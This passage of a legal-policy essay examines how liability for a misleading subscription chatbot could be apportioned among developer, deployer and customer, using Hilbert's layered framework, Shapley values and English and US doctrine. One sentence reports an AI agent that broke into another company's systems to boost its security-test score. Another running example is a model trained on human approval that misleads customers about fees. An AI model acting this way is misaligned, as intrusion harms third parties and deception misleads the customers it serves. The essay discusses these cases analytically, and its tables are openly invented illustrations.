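Pearson's shield would move a careless user's liability to someone else. A court could also divide liability among everyone who contributed, but it would need a way to set each party's share and a rule for cases where one of them can't pay.

### Hilbert's five layers

An ambitious proposal for setting the shares appeared in October in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that courts need not decide whether an AI system has intentions, because people made deliberate choices at every stage of building and using it. He sorts those choices into five layers:

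| Layer | Who mainly chooses | In the cancellation case |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | Developer and its investors | To reward answers that people approve of |
| 1. Training and alignment | Developer | The data, ratings and tests |
| 2. Deployment | Deployer | "Do not raise fees unless asked" |
| 3. Use | User | "So I can leave whenever I like?" |
| 4. Care after release | Whoever operates or uses the system | The response to 40 complaints |

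For Hilbert, a party is more responsible the more specific its intention was and the easier the harm was to foresee. He compares an AI model to a die. The maker of a one-sided die knows what every roll will show, while the maker of an ordinary die chooses the odds but not the result. Suppose that rolling the same number five times in a row does some damage. Hilbert thinks a clear warning might be enough to shift responsibility from the maker to the person rolling. (He puts the chance at 0.01%, which is about right for five sixes. For five of any number it is 1 in 1,296, or nearly 0.08%.)

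A language model is then like a die with an enormous number of sides. The developer chose the training that made the words "Yes, you can cancel at any time" likely, though it did not choose the words themselves. Hilbert would ask whether a safer design was available and whether the developer disclosed the dangers it knew about. A warning about the die works because the person holding it can stop after four rolls. The subscription company could also act on a warning, by changing its prompt, but its customer doesn't know that the answer she gets depends on chance.

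Hilbert determines liability at each layer in three steps. He first asks which deliberate choice belongs to the party and how blameworthy it was, on the usual scale from purpose down to negligence (attribution). He then asks whether that choice contributed to the harm and whether the party could have foreseen harm of that kind (causation). Finally, he asks what share the party should bear (apportionment). If nobody can separate the contributions, he defaults to joint and several liability, which lets the injured person recover the whole loss from any one of those responsible.

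As Hilbert says, lawyers already ask these questions. He wants each party's share of responsibility to be proportional to the answers on attribution and causation, but gives no scale for turning "reckless" and "a substantial cause" into a percentage.

### Is a training objective an intention about outputs?

Hilbert's argument depends on the premise that every machine-learning system starts with a goal that a person chose. That is true of today's systems, and it is a good answer to a company that blames the machine. But a person can choose a training goal without intending the outputs that follow.

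A model that hides cancellation fees and one that discloses them may have been pretrained with the same objective, so that objective can't show that either developer intended its model's behavior. A reward for approval is better evidence of intent, but true answers can also win approval.

Hilbert cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who argued that people intend the means they choose as well as the end. Her point would apply if misleading customers were the developer's means of getting good ratings, but it does not make every side effect intentional. Anscombe also held that an act can be intentional under one description but not another, an idea Hilbert includes in his question about attribution. The developer intentionally rewarded answers that people liked, but it did not intentionally reward misleading ones unless somebody there at least knew it was doing so.

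In one of Hilbert's own examples, the designers of a US healthcare algorithm used patients' past costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. As a result, the algorithm tended to give Black patients the same scores as healthier white patients. Hilbert accepts that there was no malice. The designers are responsible for a bad choice of stand-in, which sounds like carelessness rather than an intention to discriminate. Human approval is a similar stand-in for accuracy.

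He allows for this in discussing liability, where he requires only that deliberate decisions made a category of harm foreseeable. That standard is much closer to negligence than to intent, so meeting it could support a claim for negligent misrepresentation but would not prove deceit.

Hilbert is less consistent about behaviour that nobody expected. He accepts that people are less culpable for what they could not foresee, but also argues that when an AI pursues a human goal in an unexpected way, this "deepens" responsibility for setting the goal. In one of his examples, an AI agent broke into another company's systems to improve its score on a security test. The operator had deliberately disabled safety controls, so the danger was fairly easy to foresee, which is a better reason to blame the operator than the fact that the agent's behaviour was unexpected. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI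 liability clarified*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce does not generally expect developers of general-purpose models to be liable for harms that really are unforeseeable.

Hilbert also reads too much into test scores when he calls the differences between models commercial choices. On a child-safety benchmark that covers emotional grooming and manipulation, GPT-4o scored 8%, GPT-5.2 90% and the later GPT-5.4 77%. These differences do suggest that developers can influence the result, but the fall from 90% to 77% may have been an unintended side effect of some other change.

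Gervais and Nay propose treating some AI conduct as intentional. This also challenges the premise, but it would have little effect on how responsibility is divided, because people and companies would still bear it.

Hilbert admits four gaps in his framework:

- When several companies supply the data, train the model, adjust it and deploy it, it is hard to prove how much each contributed.
- Outsiders struggle to prove fault inside a model they cannot inspect.
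- Product liability focuses on the product at the time of sale, but a deployer may remove safeguards later.
- Lawsuits take years, during which the harm continues.

He thinks targeted reforms could fill them, including pooled funds, a shift in the burden of proof, clearer duties to monitor systems after release, and a specialised regulator.

### How much did each factor contribute?

Experiments could help with the problem of several contributors. Suppose an expert tests the cancellation chatbot with every combination of training, prompt and question, changing one at a time as described earlier. These invented results show how many answers in 100 mislead the customer:

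| Approval-seeking training | Slanted prompt | Leading question | Misleading answers per 100 |
|---|---|---|---:|
| No | No | No | 2 |
| Yes | No | No | 6 |
| No | Yes | No | 10 |
| No | No | Yes | 4 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 30 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 20 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 18 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 62 |

Each factor adds few misleading answers by itself. Training adds 4, the prompt adds 8 and the question adds 2, which sum to 14. Together they add 60, so most of the increase comes from the combination.

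The obvious way to measure a factor's contribution is to remove it from the full set:

- Without the training, the rate falls by 62 − 18 = 44.
- Without the slanted prompt, it falls by 62 − 20 = 42.
- Without the leading question, it falls by 62 − 30 = 32.

These reductions add up to 118, although the total increase was 60. Removing any one factor also removes the extra effect it has in combination with the others, so this method counts those extra effects more than once.

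The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a solution in 1953, for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. Imagine the factors arriving one at a time, and credit each with the increase that occurs when it arrives. Three factors can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Training adds | Prompt adds | Question adds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training, prompt, question | 6 − 2 = 4 | 30 − 6 = 24 | 62 − 30 = 32 |
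| Training, question, prompt | 6 − 2 = 4 | 62 − 20 = 42 | 20 − 6 = 14 |
| Prompt, training, question | 30 − 10 = 20 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 62 − 30 = 32 |
| Prompt, question, training | 62 − 18 = 44 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 18 − 10 = 8 |
| Question, training, prompt | 20 − 4 = 16 | 62 − 20 = 42 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Question, prompt, training | 62 − 18 = 44 | 18 − 4 = 14 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Total | 132 | 138 | 90 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 22 | 23 | 15 |

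The averages sum to 60. With the 2 misleading answers that occur anyway, they account for all 62.

The Shapley value also works where removing one factor makes no difference. In *Responsibility and blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004), Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Both rocks hit it at the same moment, and either alone would have broken it. Measuring by removal would therefore give each of them a contribution of zero, but the Shapley value gives each of them half.

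Scholars have considered using the method in law. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) cites a 2016 article on the Shapley value and apportionment, and *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) derives weights for sharing liability that match a Shapley value. But no known court decision uses the method.

A court would have good reasons to be cautious. The number of combinations doubles with every added factor, so ten factors would need 1,024 sets of tests. Small differences may also be noise. If the expert ran 100 conversations per combination, the one-point gap between training and prompt would have a margin of error of about 7 points. Reducing that margin to one point would take about 4,400 conversations per combination.

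### Causal shares are not shares of blame

The customer's question accounts for 15 of the 60 extra misleading answers, but that does not mean she deserves a quarter of the blame, because she asked a normal question. Many things contribute to any harm, and according to *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), the legal system has to select which of them to hold people responsible for. A customer who ignored a clear warning might deserve some blame, but Mills & Reeve note that non-commercial users are less likely than others to count as negligent.

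If a court leaves out her 15 and divides liability between the companies in the ratio 22 to 23, the developer's share is 22 ÷ 45, or about 49%, and the deployer's is 23 ÷ 45, or about 51%. On a 120-euro bill, the developer would pay €58.67 and the deployer €61.33.

Another reasonable way to leave her out is to treat the leading question as fixed, since customers will always ask questions like hers, and compare only the four combinations that include it. The rate then rises from 4 to 62. Training adds 16 if it comes before the prompt and 44 if it comes after, an average of 30. The prompt adds 14 if it comes first and 42 if it comes second, an average of 28. The developer's share is then about 52% and the deployer's about 48%. The same test results can therefore make either company the larger contributor, depending on how the expert leaves the customer out, and no experiment can settle that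 choice.

Knowledge or intent would shift the shares again, probably by much more, even if the misleading rates stayed the same. If the developer had warned that prompts like this one make the model omit charges, and the marketers had used this one anyway, a judge could reasonably assign 80% to the deployer. If the developer had instead hidden the problem from a deployer that asked about it, most of the blame could fall on the developer.

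English law already allows this kind of judgement. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin suggest that a deployer that has paid for a developer's defect would probably claim under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. Under that Act, a court awards what is "just and equitable" given each party's responsibility, and judges consider blame as well as causation. But the deployer can claim only if the developer was also liable to the customer, which is doubtful when the customer has lost only money.

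Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires courts in certain discrimination cases to divide fault between AI developers and deployers according to their "relative fault", but it gives no formula. A developer is not liable under the provision if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer did not intend, document, market or contract for. The provision would not apply to a misleading answer about a fee.

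Courts can divide liability equally when they lack good measurements of each party's contribution. *LEGO* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning by AI, includes an exam question about two neighbours whose goats roam together. Under the civil code in the question, each owner pays for what their own goat ate if the amounts can be worked out, and otherwise they pay equal shares. Equal shares are less suitable when the contributions clearly differ. *Causality and Association* (2007) describes an Australian asbestos case in which a judge refused to divide liability equally among employers because they had exposed the worker for different periods, at different intensities and to asbestos of different toxicity.

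### When one company cannot pay

Suppose that 1,000 customers each lose €120, and a court finds both companies liable in the ratio 22 to 23. What the customers recover depends on whether the companies owe separate shares or are jointly and severally liable:

| | Both can pay | Deployer is bankrupt | Developer is bankrupt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate shares | €120,000 | €58,667 | €61,333 |
| Joint and several liability | €120,000 | €120,000 | €120,000 |

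These figures assume that a bankrupt company pays nothing. Under joint and several liability, the solvent company could claim back the bankrupt company's share but would recover nothing. The choice of rule determines whether the customers or the solvent company bears the cost of the bankruptcy. The case for protecting the customers is that, unlike the solvent company, they did nothing wrong.

The opposing argument is strongest when the solvent company did very little wrong. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a victim who suffers a $100,000 loss and is 1% at fault. A wealthy defendant that is also 1% at fault could have to pay the remaining $99,000. A developer that supplies thousands of small companies could end up insuring the customers of every one that fails. It might respond by vetting small companies more carefully, which would be useful,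 or by refusing to deal with them at all.

Some US states compromise by applying joint and several liability only to defendants whose share of the fault is above a threshold, such as 51%. That would work badly here because who could have to pay everything would depend on how the expert treats the customer's question. The deployer has 51.1% if the expert includes the question as a factor, but the developer has 51.7% if the expert treats it as fixed.

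Another compromise is to divide the missing share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), a Californian case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, two solvent defendants with shares of 10% and 40% ended up with 20% and 80%. A claimant who was partly at fault may have to take on some of the missing share too. In *Ambriz v. Kress* (1983), the claimant, a driver who was 20% at fault, took on two-thirds of the missing share, and a defendant who was 10% at fault took on the rest.

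Juries may complicate the division by blaming the AI system, which cannot pay. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in scenarios such as a voice-cloning scam and the loss of business data. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI at least once. The researchers then told all participants that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share moved to the victim or the person using the system.

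That figure assumes that the deployer should have taken on the AI's whole share, which is debatable. If everyone's share had grown in proportion, some blame would still have moved to the victim and the user. After allowing for this, the researchers found a shift away from the deployer in only 26 of 95 judgements. Such a shift still matters to a victim whose compensation shrinks as a result.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. This would protect the victim when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but they acknowledge that it wouldn't when blame shifts to the victim. One objection is that jurors might invent fault to make a rich defendant pay. In the experiment, after participants learned of a rule that made a certain threshold matter, only 10 of 258 judgements crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison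 group. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for the victim to recover some compensation. The study treated the developer and the deployer as one company and left the division of responsibility between them to their contract.

### When nobody can prove the cause

A claimant usually has to show that she would not have suffered the loss if the defendant had not done wrong. On the invented figures, the cancellation customer could probably show this against either company. Without the slanted prompt, the rate would have been 20 instead of 62, so the prompt made the difference in about 42 of every 62 misleading answers, or 68%. For the training, the figure is 44 in 62, or 71%. Both percentages are above the 50% that a civil court normally requires, assuming that neither the prompt nor the training ever prevents a misleading answer.

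Now suppose a different prompt raises the number of misled customers from 40 to 60 in every 100. That is 20 more customers, but the chance that the prompt made the difference for any one of the 60 is only 20 in 60. Each of them would probably fail if she had to prove that the prompt caused her loss.

English law has two ways around this problem. In a few kinds of case, the claimant need only prove that the defendant materially increased the risk of harm. The House of Lords accepted this in *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002) for workers who had breathed asbestos at several jobs and could not prove which exposure caused their cancer. Under the doctrine of material contribution to damage, a defendant can also be liable for contributing to a harm that would have happened anyway, as Suzy did with her rock. According to Mills & Reeve, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce sees no reason why courts could not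 use either approach for AI harms where the usual test is impractical.

Either approach would help the customer prove causation, but she would still have to show that the company was careless. Proving causation also doesn't settle how much the company owes. *Causality and Association* notes that the defendants in *Fairchild* never raised the question of dividing liability between them. Four years later, in *Barker v Corus*, the House of Lords limited each employer's liability to its own share of the risk. Parliament quickly reversed that for mesothelioma, the cancer in those cases, but not for other harms. A customer who relied on increased risk might therefore recover only part of her loss from each company.

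Shifting the burden of proof would help her more, because she can't see how the system was trained or prompted. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired at a quail and a pellet hit their companion in the eye. He could not tell whose gun it came from. The Supreme Court of California made each hunter prove that the pellet was not his, since otherwise two careless people could escape liability by blaming each other. A developer and a deployer could escape liability in the same way.

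Hilbert proposes to presume that an AI system was defective if it caused a foreseeable kind of harm. The company could rebut the presumption by showing that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. In his example, a health chatbot answers a neutral question with dangerous misinformation, and the patient can't trace the answer to any particular setting.

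American law on toxic waste puts a similar burden on polluters. Hilbert describes each polluter as liable for its share, but under the usual rule a polluter can be liable for the whole clean-up unless it proves a reasonable basis for dividing the harm. Two railway companies did so in *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009). They had owned 19% of a contaminated site and leased out that land for 45% of the period in question, and the chemicals spilled there accounted for about two-thirds of the contamination. The trial judge multiplied these figures to get about 6%, then raised the share to 9% to allow for error. Since the Supreme Court accepted this calculation, a court might also accept a carefully tested estimate for a chatbot.

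But the burden should match what each company can find out. A small deployer can explain its prompt and show how it tested the chatbot, but it can't prove anything about how another company trained the model.

### Pooled funds and indemnities

A pooled fund can compensate people without anyone having to decide who was at fault. Hilbert points to the US vaccine-injury fund, financed by an excise tax on every dose, and to the insurance fund shared by American nuclear operators. In about 60% of the vaccine fund's awards, the government settles without deciding whether the vaccine caused the injury. This approach suits serious injuries whose cause is uncertain. Hilbert sees such funds as a supplement to fault-based liability.

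A fund could reward companies for misleading customers about fees. Suppose two companies each have 100,000 conversations about cancellation a year. One misleads customers in 2% of them and the other in 62%, and each misleading answer costs customers €12 on average. The losses are €24,000 and €744,000. If both companies paid the same levy to cover the total, each would pay €384,000, which is 16 times the harm the careful company caused and about half the harm the other caused. The fund could instead charge according to each company's record, but it would then need to measure how often each one misleads customers, which the fund was supposed to make unnecessary.

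The companies can also divide the loss themselves through indemnities. If the developer's standard terms require the deployer to cover all claims about the chatbot's answers, the developer could pay its €58.67 to the customer and then recover it from the deployer. As long as the deployer is solvent, it would then bear both companies' shares, however the court had divided them. The contract would not reduce what the customer can claim.

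In the discrimination cases it covers, Colorado's new law generally bars developers and deployers from using a contract to pass on liability for their own acts or omissions, although they can still buy insurance. A developer that followed the law's disclosure rules may keep an indemnity for uses it did not intend. An existing state statute, *C.R.S. Section 13-21-111.5*, similarly voids most construction contract clauses that require one company to cover another's negligence. The legislature reasoned that making businesses responsible for their own actions would improve safety and help building firms get adequate insurance.

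If a small company rents a model on terms it can't negotiate, and those terms make it pay for the developer's mistakes, the developer has less reason to fix them. An indemnity between two large companies is easier to defend, because they can bargain over the price of the risk.

### What records would each method need?

| Method | Main records |
|---|---|
| Shapley shares | The original model, prompt and settings, plus a neutral version of each for comparison |
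| Joint and several liability | Proof that each company is liable, and of what each has already paid |
| Material contribution | Tests showing that a company's choice had more than a trivial effect |
| Burden shifting | The customer's conversation, and each company's tests, complaints and changes |
| Pooled fund | Each company's number of conversations and rate of harm |
| Indemnity | The contract, and a dated history of who changed the model or prompt |

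Many companies would struggle to produce these. In a review of 122 studies of accountability for language models, Chaturvedi and colleagues write that deployments routinely lack a traceable record of how the system produced a given output. They also found that researchers had argued for most accountability measures without testing them.

Keeping every conversation would create a privacy problem, since customers tell chatbots about their health, debts and families. But a deployer could keep dated copies of its prompts, settings and cancellation terms without storing anything about its customers, and the developer could keep the old model. A customer could then supply the conversation if she had saved it.
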